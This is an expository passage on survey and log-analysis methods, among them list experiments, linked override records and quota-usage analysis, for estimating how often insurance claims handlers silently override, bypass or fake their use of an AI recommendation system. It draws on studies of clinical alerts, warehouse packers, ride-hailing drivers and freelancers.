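The harmless statements should also fit in a staff survey. If a confession about claims appears in a list about pets and holidays, everyone will see what the survey is for. But the statements should not cover anything the employer already records. If they were about taking leave, working from home or visiting a claimant, the insurer could check its files to see how many were true of a handler, subtract that number from her count and see whether she had admitted a silent override.

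Boring and Delfgaauw worded their sensitive statements so that agreeing was the socially acceptable answer, because earlier studies had found that list experiments work better that way. The insurer could use the statement "I followed the AI's recommendation on every claim, or recorded that I hadn't" and subtract the estimated share of handlers who agree from 100% to get the share who departed from a recommendation without recording it. But this wording is clumsier, and handlers who misread it would add error to the estimate.

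### Testing for a design effect

A long list can change how people judge the harmless statements. A handler who notices the sensitive statement may become wary and give a low number regardless of the true count. Blair and Imai devised a test for this that uses only the table of counts.

Adding a statement can raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged. Because no one's count can fall, no more people should answer "0" on the long list than on the short one, and here the figures are 45 and 80. Because no one's count can rise by more than one, at least as many people should answer "0" or "1" on the long list as answer "0" on the short list, and here the figures are 250 and 80. The test makes the same two comparisons at every count. If one of them fails, the estimated size of some group is negative, and the test calculates whether chance could explain it.

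If 95 people had answered "0" on the long list, the data would imply that −15 people had silently overridden the AI and had nothing else to count. That is impossible, but with only 500 people per group, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, so the test would not reject the list. *List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2022) gives an example where the test does find a problem, with one group estimated at −1.7% of respondents (*p* = 0.022).

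Passing the test for design effects is weak evidence that a list works. The test can miss a design effect if some people raise their counts and others lower them, if the sensitive statement is true of about half the respondents, or if respondents lie about the sensitive statement. It also has little power in small samples.

### The double list

In a double list, every respondent answers two lists with different harmless statements. Half of them see the sensitive statement in list A and the other half see it in list B, so everyone contributes information about it. The estimate is the average of the two differences:

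estimate = ½[(mean A, long − mean A, short) + (mean B, long − mean B, short)]

If list A gives 18% and list B gives 12%, the combined estimate is their average, 15%. The combined estimate has about half the variance of a single list's. With 1,000 handlers and statements like those in the draft, this reduces the margin of error from 11 points to about 8. With the improved statements and all 1,200 handlers, the margin would be about 5.5 points, which is probably the best the insurer could do.

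Matching items across the two lists can further reduce the estimate's variance. If list A includes "I usually ate lunch at my desk", list B could include "I usually worked through my afternoon break". People who count one will tend to count the other. The estimate compares each group's long-list answers with its own short-list answers, so much of this variation between people cancels out. The analysis has to keep each person's two answers together, as Sehgal and colleagues did in their study of hidden AI use.

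Showing two similar lists in a row can make the sensitive statement stand out. A handler who sees it in the first list may answer both cautiously, while one who sees it in the second has already answered the first. The survey team should therefore randomize whether the statement appears in the first or second list and check whether the estimate differs between the two groups.

There is also some evidence that double lists perform worse. Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler (2019) found in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, a meta-analysis presented at a conference, that double lists raised estimates above those from direct questions by less than single lists did. Double lists might elicit fewer honest admissions, or they might only produce fewer false ones, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

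### Careless answers

Suppose 10% of handlers pick a number at random without reading. On the short list they pick from 0 to 4, which averages 2.0, and on the long list from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5. Their answers alone give a difference of 0.5, as if half of them had silently overridden the AI. If a share *c* of handlers answer this way and the true rate is π*, the expected estimate is (1 − c)π* + c/2, just as for random answers in the crosswise model. With *c* at 10%, a true rate of 18% gives an expected estimate of 21.2%, which is a tolerable error. But a true rate of 1% gives 5.9%, and if nobody has silently overridden the AI, the expected estimate is still 5%.

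The bias from careless respondents depends on how they pick their answers. Those who always answer "1" create no difference between the lists, so they pull the estimate toward zero. Those who always pick the highest number distort the estimate most, because they answer "4" on the shorter list and "5" on the longer one, so the estimate counts them all as having the sensitive behavior.

Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, describes how careless respondents can distort a real survey. After the 2012 US election, he and two colleagues used a list experiment to ask Americans whether they had voted under someone else's name. About 2.5% of those given the long list, which included the statement about voting fraud, said that all five statements were true. Taken literally, their answers meant that at least five million people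 had cast fraudulent ballots, but many of these respondents had rushed through the survey.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers replaced the sensitive statement with one about being abducted by aliens, and 2.4% again chose the maximum. If those answers were true, these people had been abducted by aliens, served on a jury, had a tax audit, had a flight canceled and received telemarketing calls, all in the same year.

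The simple difference in means performed well, with estimates close to zero for both voter fraud and alien abduction. A more complex regression model, which Blair and Imai recommend for finding out *who* did the act, gave very high rates with narrow margins of error. That model assumes everyone who gives the maximum answer is truthful, so a few careless respondents can badly distort its estimates. The insurer would be safer using the simple difference, especially if it expects silent overrides to be rare.

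The statement about aliens was a *placebo item*, an extra statement whose true rate the researchers already know. The insurer could run a second pair of lists with a placebo item that is true of nobody, such as "I appeared on national television to discuss a claim", and use it like the crosswise model's anchor question. But the placebo estimate would have a standard error of more than 5 points, so it could reveal only a large problem.

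Adding the same statement to the *short* list works better. Both lists then have five statements, so people who click at random average 2.5 on each, and those who always choose the maximum answer 5 on each. Careless people no longer create a difference between the lists, and the expected estimate becomes (1 − c)π*. With 10% careless answers, a true rate of 1% gives an estimate of 0.9%, and a true rate of 18% gives 16.2%. This correction works only if the statement is false for everyone, and a ridiculous statement may encourage people to treat the survey as a joke.

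### How well the method works

*Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann, 2021) combined 303 comparisons between list experiments and direct questions from 89 articles. On average, the lists gave higher estimates for discreditable acts and lower estimates for creditable ones, which the researchers considered more honest. The average gain was 8.5 percentage points in the 2019 presentation, which covered the same number of articles and comparisons. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (Li and Van den Noortgate, 2022) found a similar gain of 8.9 points across 54 studies.

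The results vary widely. Junkermann and colleagues calculated that a new study could expect a difference from −11 to +28 points, and concluded that the method works but isn't reliable. These comparisons also rely on the "more is better" criterion, so some of the average gain may come from random answers.

List experiments look less encouraging in studies where the true answers are known. Kuhn and Vivyan, in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, surveyed people in New Zealand and London after the 2017 general elections and checked official records to see who had voted. Some nonvoters falsely claimed to have voted when asked directly. The list experiments did not reduce these false claims, and they appeared to add false admissions of not voting by people who had voted. When both kinds of error were counted, direct questions did significantly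 better in both places.

Both list experiments passed the standard diagnostics despite this problem, and they looked like improvements because they gave higher estimates of nonvoting than direct questions did. Kuhn and Vivyan detected the problem only because they analyzed voters and nonvoters separately. In London, they found evidence that an important cause was people answering with too little effort. The samples were relatively well educated, and the researchers expect more errors of this kind among people with less education.

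Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They asked 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel about three things that almost nobody has experienced: dengue fever, Chagas disease and receiving a donated organ. Five of the six list estimates were close to zero. The sixth was 9.6%, for organ recipients in the Swiss panel. Many people in that panel had rushed through the questionnaire, and even direct questions gave rates of 2% to 3%. In the same surveys, the crosswise model gave false-positive rates of 5% to 15%.

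List experiments can produce false admissions. Wolter and Diekmann cite a study in which 12% of respondents appeared to have been invited to dinner by the prime minister of Singapore. List experiments seem less prone to them than the crosswise model, but the number of false admissions depends heavily on who the respondents are and how carefully they answer.

None of these studies tested people who could lose their jobs over an honest answer. Failing to vote is mildly embarrassing, and Kuhn and Vivyan say list experiments should work better when the topic is more sensitive or the behavior more common. Silent overrides at the insurer might meet both conditions.

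### Evidence from employees

In personnel research, Dalton, Wimbush and Daily proposed the method in 1994 for estimating how common sensitive behavior is, and Wimbush and Dalton applied it to employee theft three years later. Theft resembles a silent override in the ways that matter for a survey. In both cases, the employee would be admitting to her own punishable conduct, and the employer may have no complete record to check her answers against.

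Boring and Delfgaauw's survey is more recent and better documented, though it measured attitudes instead of behavior. In the summer of 2022, an online panel company recruited 703 workers in France and 921 in the US from information technology, finance, law, business consultancy and engineering. One group gave a single count for each list of five statements, while the other gave a count for the four harmless statements and answered the sensitive one directly.

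In both France and the US, support for the statement that diversity policies "do more good than harm" was 18 points higher when people answered openly than when they answered through the list. In France, 74.6% said openly that they disliked sexist jokes at work, but the estimate from the list was 50.6%. There was no gap among US workers on sexist jokes.

Several checks support the results. A placebo statement about having a Netflix subscription produced no significant difference between the groups, and the lists passed the design-effect test. Both groups also gave similar answers to direct questions on the same topics later in the survey, which suggests that they held the same views and differed only in how openly they had to state them.

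Managers concealed more than other employees did, particularly in France. They stated more support for diversity policies than other staff did, but their estimated real support was lower. If this also applies to AI, the insurer's enthusiastic team leaders may not follow the system's recommendations, but only a separate study could show whether it does. An outside company ran this survey, so respondents had less to fear than handlers answering their own employer.

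### When a direct question would be more accurate

*Errata*, a list of corrections to Blair and colleagues' paper, reports that a list experiment has a smaller total error than a direct question only when the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000.

If 18% of the insurer's handlers have silently overridden the AI, about 31% of those handlers would have to deny it to bias a direct question by 5.6 points. With fewer denials, the direct question would be more accurate than a list experiment with 1,000 respondents and the draft lists. For rare acts, the direct question can be more accurate even if everyone who has done it lies. If the true rate were 5% and all of those handlers denied it, the direct question would give 0% and be off by 5 points, which is still less than the list's standard error of 5.7.

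Past studies suggest that the bias is often below the threshold. Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on topics where researchers had expected people to lie. Where the researchers expected underreporting, the two methods differed by only 3.5 percentage points on average, according to the corrected figures. But most of these studies concerned politics and prejudice, and the difference varied widely between topics.

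Small differences in what people have to admit can also affect how openly they answer direct questions. After Kenya's 2007 election, direct questions and a list experiment gave about the same figure for how many people had received money from a politician. But the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure than direct questions for how many had voted for someone because of the money. Handlers may likewise be willing to say that they disagree with the AI but much less willing to say that they acted on that disagreement.

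A list experiment hides a handler's answer only from other people, so it can't correct for forgetting or for her wish to think well of herself.

The insurer's best design, a double list with the improved statements given to all 1,200 handlers, has a standard error of about 2.8 points. It would be more accurate than a direct question if more than about 15% of the handlers who had silently overridden the AI denied it when asked directly. If 10% of handlers answered the lists at random, that threshold would rise to about 23%. Adding the false statement to both short lists would undo part of that increase.

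## Override records and other system logs

The insurer's computers record what handlers did, including what they would not admit in a survey. But each system records only part of how a claim was handled, so an analyst who checks only the AI's log will miss most of what handlers want to hide.

### What the override button counts

The log includes only the overrides that handlers choose to record by pressing the override button. Each entry shows the handler's name and typed reason, so if managers began reviewing every override, the number recorded would probably fall. The director wouldn't be able to tell from the log whether handlers had started following the AI or had just stopped recording their overrides.

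The best evidence on how much clicks differ from actions comes from studies of clinical alerts, the warnings and suggestions that pop up when a doctor opens a patient's record or orders a drug. Most of these alerts use fixed rules rather than AI. Nothing suggests that the doctors in these studies were hiding anything, so the gaps between their clicks and their actions show how poorly a click can represent an action even when nobody has a motive to conceal it.

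In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert that suggested treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases and postponed it in 14.6%. When they accepted it, the suggested orders went into a cart to await a signature, and doctors signed only about a third of them. Counting "accept" clicks as treatment would therefore have overstated treatment about threefold.

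The clicks also made some compliance look like noncompliance. Doctors who saw the alert signed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who never saw it. Since they signed so few orders inside the alert, some of them had probably dismissed it and then followed its advice. A handler can likewise press the override button, reconsider and settle the claim as the AI recommended.

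Doctors who overrode the alert had to give a reason, but those who clicked "remind me next visit" didn't. In 18 of the 182 postponements, the doctor later postponed the alert again. Samal and colleagues think competing demands may explain this, but they also raise the possibility of a workaround. If the insurer adds a "decide later" button, it should check how those claims end.

### Linking the recommendation, the decision and the action

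To find silent overrides, an analyst has to join three records for each claim:

- *The recommendation*: what the AI advised, and when the handler first opened it.
- *The recorded decision*: "accept" or "override", with the time and any typed reason.
- *The action carried out*: the payment, the refusal letter or the investigation.

The AI's log supplies the first two, and the payment system, letter archive and phone records supply the third. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) lists the fields its developers extracted to do this for clinical alerts. They include a separate identifier for each appearance of an alert, the times it appeared and the clinician responded, the override reason and the resulting signed orders. At the insurer, a separate identifier for each recommendation matters because a handler who adds a document may get a second recommendation.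 Comparing the payment with the first one would then produce a false mismatch.

The analyst also needs a rule for deciding whether the action matches the recommendation. This is easy for "pay" and "refuse" but harder for "investigate", because an honest investigation often ends in a payment. The handler who closed his investigation after twenty minutes without phoning anyone would count as compliant under a rule that only requires an opened investigation. A better rule might require at least one call, letter or database search before the payment.

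For some actions, the analyst needs a deadline after which the action counts as not done. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether doctors who overrode a drug warning and promised to monitor the patient had in fact ordered the test. They allowed three days for one drug and up to 12 weeks for others. The insurer should set its own deadlines before it sees any results, because an analyst who chooses them afterward can raise or lower the measured rate.

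*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), an emergency department study, inferred overrides from the completed order instead of from a click. If an alert warned that two drugs interact and the doctor ordered both, the alert counted as overridden. A doctor and a nurse then checked the classifications by reading a sample of 20 cases for each type of alert, including both overridden and followed alerts.

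### A worked example for 10,000 claims

Suppose the insurer takes 10,000 closed claims for which its rules required handlers to use the AI. The analyst links the records and reads the file for every mismatch. If the file contains a good reason for the change, such as new evidence, the analyst counts the claim as following the AI's recommendation.

| Recorded in the AI's log | Settled as recommended | Settled differently | Total |
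|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,120 | 95 | 9,215 |
| Overridden | 25 | 260 | 285 |
| No recommendation opened before the decision | – | – | 500 |
| Total | | | 10,000 |

Handlers opened the recommendation in time for 9,500 of these claims, so

recorded override rate = 285/9,500 = 3.0%

silent override rate = 95/9,500 = 1.0%

bypass rate = 500/10,000 = 5.0%

Handlers accepted 97% of the recommendations they opened, but they accepted and carried out the recommendation on only 9,120 of the 10,000 claims (91.2%). On the other 880, they recorded an override, silently overrode the AI or bypassed it. They used the override button on 285 of these, fewer than a third.

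The two cells for bypassed claims are empty because the AI made no recommendation to compare with the outcome. The insurer could run those 500 claims through the AI now. If its recommendations match the handlers' decisions on nearly all of them, the handlers were probably bypassing it to save time. If a third of the recommendations differ, the handlers may have been avoiding answers they expected to dislike. This test works only if the analyst uses the version of the AI that was running at the time and the facts that were then in the file.

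These rates describe decisions rather than handlers. A random sample of 10,000 claims contains only about eight from each handler, so it can't show how many handlers ever silently override the AI. To find that out, the insurer would have to link all 600,000 claims for the year. This takes more computing but not much more human work until someone has to read the mismatched files.

### Where the denominators come from

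The AI's log doesn't include claims that never reached the AI, so a bypass rate calculated from the log alone would always be zero. The total of 10,000 claims has to come from the claims register, where the company opens a file as soon as a customer reports a loss.

To get the 9,500, the analyst again starts from the register and keeps only the claims whose recommendation the handler opened before the decision letter went out. The letter's date comes from the mail system. A raw count from the AI's log would include duplicates, test entries and recommendations that handlers opened only after deciding, such as the ten that one handler opened on a Friday afternoon (see the section on faked use).

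Exemptions also need an outside source. Suppose the register originally held 10,250 claims, and the IT department's server records show that 250 of them arrived while the AI was down, leaving the 10,000 eligible claims. But handlers used the outage code on 400 claims, including 150 that arrived while the AI was working. An analyst who trusted the code would count 350 bypasses among 9,850 claims, or 3.6%, and would miss the people who used a false code to hide a bypass.

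Hospitals that use barcodes to check drugs have the same problem with denominators. A nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it, and the computer warns of a mismatch. A dose given without scanning leaves no record in the scanner's log, so an observer has to count it. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports on trained observers who joined 272 nurses on drug rounds in four Dutch hospitals. They saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations, or 62.7%. The most common kind was procedural, which included not scanning at all.

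Many of these workarounds had an innocent cause. In 1,017 cases the problem was with scanning the patient, for example because the patient had no barcoded wristband. The nurses knew observers were watching them, though not exactly what they were recording, so the nurses may have been more careful than usual.

A smaller study on one British ward shows how much the measured rate of noncompliance depends on which cases count as eligible. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (2020) reports that nurses scanned 243 of 294 doses, leaving 17% unscanned, but 39 doses had no barcode that the system could scan. Of the remaining 255, nurses failed to scan 12, or 5%. Eleven of those were injections of a single drug that they prepared in another room, so moving a scanner might have done more than reminding nurses of the rule.

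### Checking the links by hand

Two linked records can disagree even when nobody has broken a rule. A supervisor may have reversed the decision, the customer may have withdrawn the claim, or someone may have typed the wrong claim number. At Amazon's warehouses, Cheon and Erickson found discrepancies between the work the system tracked and the work people had done, and someone had to resolve them.

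Failed links especially distort the bypass rate. If the analyst can't match 1% of the 9,500 consultations to their claims, 95 of those claims look like bypasses, and the rate rises from 5.0% to about 6.0%. To catch this, someone should search the AI's log by policy number and date for a random sample of perhaps 200 apparent bypasses. In this example, about 32 of the 200 would be failed links.

Some files won't contain enough information to classify a mismatch. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), a study of a system that didn't collect override reasons, gave its reviewers a "nondecidable" category for such cases. The insurer should use the same category and report the silent override rate to the director as a range. If 20 more mismatches were impossible to classify, the rate would lie between 1.0% and 1.2%.

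A reviewer also has to read a sample of the claims that look compliant, because reviewing only the mismatches can't reveal silent overrides that the rule missed. The sample has to be large. If the reviewer reads 300 of the 9,120 claims that handlers apparently accepted and carried out, and finds no silent overrides, the true rate among the 9,120 could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/300). That would mean about 91 more silent overrides, almost as many as the analyst had already found. A later section explains how to correct the estimate for both kinds of error.

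Reviewers can't see actions that were never recorded. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* (2019), a survey of Nebraska pharmacists, respondents described people scanning a drug after giving it to the patient, or scanning one bottle and also dispensing from a second that turned out to be a different product. The scan looks correct in both cases. Similarly, a handler at the insurer who knows that an investigation requires a phone call could call the claimant and talk only about things unrelated to the claim.

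### Time, clicks and edits

The AI's log also contains weaker signals, such as how long a recommendation stayed on screen. They take no extra effort to collect, but none can identify noncompliance by itself.

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer accepts an AI recommendation after four seconds. She may not have read it, but four seconds is enough for a simple claim, such as a cracked windshield with a receipt attached, and she may have studied the file before opening the recommendation. To check fairly, the insurer can compare her times on simple and complicated claims. If she takes four seconds on both, the insurer has a reason to look further, mainly to see whether she is approving recommendations without examining them.

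Long times are no more reliable, because the handler may have left the desk. Software usually deals with this by counting only "active" time, but the result depends on how long a pause it allows before it stops counting. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022) reviewed 58 articles that measured active use of health records and found that only 34 described how they defined it. One major vendor's measure treats a user as inactive after five seconds without input, so someone who reads a recommendation for 40 seconds without touching the mouse may appear to have spent very little time on it.

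Time on screen also can't show where a person was looking. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), which studied people reading chest X-rays with AI advice, measured how long their eyes rested on the X-ray separately from how long they took to answer. The insurer could hardly track the eyes of 1,200 handlers, but it could ask twenty volunteers to wear an eye tracker for a day and check whether time on screen is a useful measure.

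Records of whether a handler opened the AI's explanation have similar problems. An experienced handler may not need the explanation, and another may open it without reading it. The type of message also affects whether people look further. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019), primary care doctors went straight to the patient's record after 28.1% of alerts that only gave information, but after 54.8% of those that recommended a medication. The insurer should therefore compare handlers only on similar recommendations, and check whether they had the claim file open in another program.

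Edits after acceptance are more direct evidence of covert noncompliance. If a handler accepts the recommendation "refuse" and changes the outcome to "pay" ten minutes later, that may be a silent override in two steps. The handler may also have been responding to an invoice that arrived in between, which the analyst can check from the time stamps on the documents, or correcting a mistaken click. Samal and colleagues examined eight medication orders that doctors had later canceled as errors. In four of them, the patient had pointed out the mistake. One patient had found a drug on her list that she had never taken, and her doctor replied that he had apparently ordered it through a misunderstanding.

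### Reasons for overriding

A typed reason seems to explain why a person overrode the system, and sometimes what they intend to do instead. Slight and colleagues tested whether doctors did what they had said they would. They studied warnings about drug interactions at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. From 2009 to 2011, doctors and other prescribers overrode about 60% of these warnings, and each time they had to choose a reason from a menu.

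The researchers picked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides clinically appropriate, then searched the patients' charts for evidence that the prescriber had acted on the stated reason.

| Stated reason | Appropriate overrides checked | Chart matched the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 35.5% |
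| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 60% |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 80.8% |

The chart matched the stated reason in 63.3% of all 338 cases. It matched promises about the future less often than statements about the past, as one would expect if people pick whichever reason closes the window fastest. But some doctors surely meant to order the test and forgot, and some patients may have had it elsewhere. Because the sample came from the prescribers who overrode most, the percentages may not apply to others.

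A prescriber who leaves the override reason blank may still have had one. In 80 cases in the same study, the prescriber chose "other" and typed nothing. The charts contained a possible reason for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs together before.

Many people stop trying when they have to give a reason thousands of times. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they selected "physician approved override", which only repeats that someone overrode the alert. They typed their own reason in fewer than 1 case in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

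The insurer should check a random sample of typed reasons against the files. If a handler typed "police report confirms the burglary", the file should contain a police report that arrived before the override. It makes sense to publish the share of reasons that were confirmed alongside the reasons, because a chart of unverified reasons mostly shows which menu options handlers find convenient to select.

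Sometimes people override a system because the system is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that told hospital doctors to verify the drugs a patient took at home. It appeared when doctors entered the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. To tell faulty recommendations from resistant handlers, the insurer can break down overrides by type of recommendation and by handler. If most handlers override the same type, the AI probably handles those claims poorly. If a few handlers override every type, the insurer should talk to them.

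### Two field studies of deviation

Studies of warehouses and ride-hailing show what a company can learn when it records both the algorithm's instruction and the worker's action. The researchers' methods did not depend on workers concealing anything, so the results concern departures from an algorithm in general, not covert ones in particular.

Packers at the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages and that doing so slowed packing. They attributed some departures to packers who had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution, and others to packers who couldn't, or didn't care to, carry out a complicated instruction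 exactly.

When a packer used a larger box than the algorithm prescribed, the record doesn't show which of these happened. But the researchers trained a model that could predict fairly well which packages a packer was likely to switch to a larger box, and they changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the model flagged, the switching rate fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

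So changing the instructions eliminated about a fifth of the switches in that group, with no extra supervision. The insurer could run a similar test by finding the claims on which silent overrides are most common and giving a random half of them a revised recommendation.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform whose algorithm recommended where to wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their past experience of that place and time. They also tended to go where other drivers went, especially when uncertain. More experienced drivers, and drivers for whom the recommendations had worked out well, copied others less and followed the algorithm more.

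The platform's data covered each task in detail, so the researchers could compare where a driver went with the advice he was given. The data didn't show whether he had read the advice or what he thought of it. The researchers also surveyed drivers. Another thing no log records is the conflict of interest between the driver and the platform. The algorithm aimed to make the whole system efficient, which isn't always best for the driver who has to move.

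If copying works the same way among claims handlers, silent overrides should cluster in teams. The insurer's linked records could reveal such clusters but not whether copying caused them, because a team may also share a good reason to override the AI. For example, handlers who cover a recently flooded town may all know that the AI is wrong about basements there.

### When people know who will see the log

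Handlers who know that the company compares its records may act differently. Almog's experiment with freelancers is the best evidence on how much such knowledge can change behavior. The freelancers knew which figures an evaluator would see and had no rule to break, so the study concerns open choices about AI advice rather than covert noncompliance.

In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US workers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to sort blurred images into 16 categories. Each worker saw 50 images. They first chose a category on their own and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Almog correctly told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

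An HR specialist would score the workers, and 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker was likely to be in the same task with the same AI.

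| | Switching hidden from the evaluator | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the hidden group's data, that group's benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly the visible group's level, which means the visible group gave up good advice as readily as bad.

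Half of the visible group also learned that the specialist knew they all had strong records on the platform, but this made no difference. Some workers explained that the reassurance raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

Their fear had some basis. When Almog later paid returning workers to rate one another, they gave lower ratings to those who had relied on the AI, even though the raters' pay depended on picking accurate partners. Three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

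Almog's software recorded every switch in both groups, and the groups differed only in who would see the total. Workers were therefore reacting to the audience rather than to the recording itself. This means an announced log measures how people behave when they think a particular person will look at it. At the insurer, a log that only an outside analyst can read by name should distort behavior less than one the director sees, if handlers believe that only the analyst can see their names.

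The effect won't have the same size or direction at the insurer. Almog's freelancers used the AI less because they wanted to look confident in their own judgment. The insurer's director championed the AI, so handlers who expect her to read the log are more likely to click "accept". That would lower their recorded override rate, regardless of how they handled the payments.

The insurer can estimate the effect of announcing that it will link the records if it still has records from before the announcement and the law lets it use them. Suppose the recorded override rate was 3.0% and the silent rate 1.0% before the announcement. If the rates afterward are 3.8% and 0.2%, handlers are overriding the AI as often as before but now record nearly all of their overrides. If they are 3.0% and 0.2%, handlers have probably stopped making some of the overrides they used to hide, or have found a way to hide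 them that the linked records don't cover. To separate the effect of the announcement from a change in the claims themselves, the insurer could tell one office a month before another and compare the two, although the second office may hear the news early.

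## Detecting faked use and altered inputs

Linked records expose a silent override because the payment doesn't match the recommendation the handler accepted, but faked use and altered inputs leave no such mismatch. If a handler opens a recommendation only to look compliant, the record still correctly shows that it was opened. If a handler enters $4,900 for a $5,200 loss, the system bases its recommendation on the lower figure, and the handler follows it. Each record looks normal by itself, so an analyst has to look across many records for patterns that honest work would be unlikely to produce.

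### A quota of 200 queries

The medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied opened its AI assistant to office, sales and technical staff in March 2025. The assistant searches the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. By the end of the month only 14.8% of these employees had tried it, so the company introduced its quota of 200 queries a month. The share who had tried the assistant rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June.

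Three months after use became compulsory, about four in ten employees had sent no queries. The company could see this in its query counts, so their noncompliance wasn't covert. Any faked use came from the employees who did send queries, and Gong and colleagues had the text and time of each query.

Monthly query totals clustered at the quota of 200. Of all employee-months (one employee's record for one month) with at least one query, 12% had exactly 200 queries and 95% had no more than 220. If that 95% had been spread evenly from 1 to 220, each total would have accounted for about 0.4% of employee-months.

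Employees also rushed to meet the deadline. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few accounted for 7% to 8%. At the early pace, a month of 21 workdays would have produced about 63% as many queries, so the late rush added about 37% of the total. Some of those extra queries may have been real questions that people had put off.

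These figures don't measure the share of employees who faked their use, because the spike at 200 would include both someone who sent 195 useful queries and added five fake ones and someone who made up all 200. The researchers had to read the queries to find out how much of the activity was fake.

### Separating work from filler

Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already sent that month. They also had a language model label every query as clearly about the employee's work, only loosely related to work, or off-task, which included personal questions. The model saw the query's text and the employee's position, department and branch, but not the date, the quota in force or the employee's sales, so these could not influence the label. By these measures, 31% of queries under the original quota were repeated or off-task.

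To check the model, three people labeled 1,000 randomly chosen queries using the same information. The researchers compared the model's labels with the majority's using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose there are only two labels, and the model and the people each call 200 of the 1,000 queries off-task. If they agree on 940 queries, the observed agreement is 94%. Two labelers who each picked 20% of the queries at random would agree on about 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.81.

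The study's kappa was high, at 0.815. The three people agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.872 on a version of kappa for several labelers. Most disagreements were between neighboring labels, especially the two kinds of work-related query, which the researchers combined anyway.

Kappa doesn't show whether a classifier makes one kind of error more often than the other. In the example, 30 of the model's 200 off-task labels are wrong, but it also misses 30 off-task queries, so its off-task total is right. If it had missed only five, the total would have been too high. An insurer that uses a classifier should therefore report both kinds of error as well as kappa.

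Agreement with human readers also can't show why an employee sent a query. The labeling rules treat a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so a salesperson could type 200 different product names without any being counted as low-quality. But the examples of off-task queries include a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. The people who sent those may have wanted the answers, which would make the queries private use of a work tool rather than faked use.

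Repeating a query can also be useful because a second attempt may bring a better answer. Gong and colleagues reply that repetition clustered near the deadline and fell when the quota fell, even though the assistant had not changed.

### What disappeared when the quota fell

A better test of faking is to reduce the reason for it and see what people stop doing. After headquarters halved the quota to 100, 27 branches switched at different times between July and December, and the rest kept the old quota. Gong and colleagues compared the branches using a method called difference-in-differences:

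effect = change in branches that switched − change over the same months in branches that had not

Suppose employees in the first group go from 110 queries a month to 75, and those in the second from 100 to 94. The estimated effect is −35 − (−6), or −29 queries. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything common to all branches, such as a holiday or growing familiarity with AI.

The comparison assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The evidence for this is fairly good. Usage followed similar trends before the switch, and a branch's size and earlier usage did not predict when it switched. When the researchers shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, the estimated effects were centered on zero. In each branch, the cluster of employees near 200 moved toward 100 only after that branch switched.

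| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
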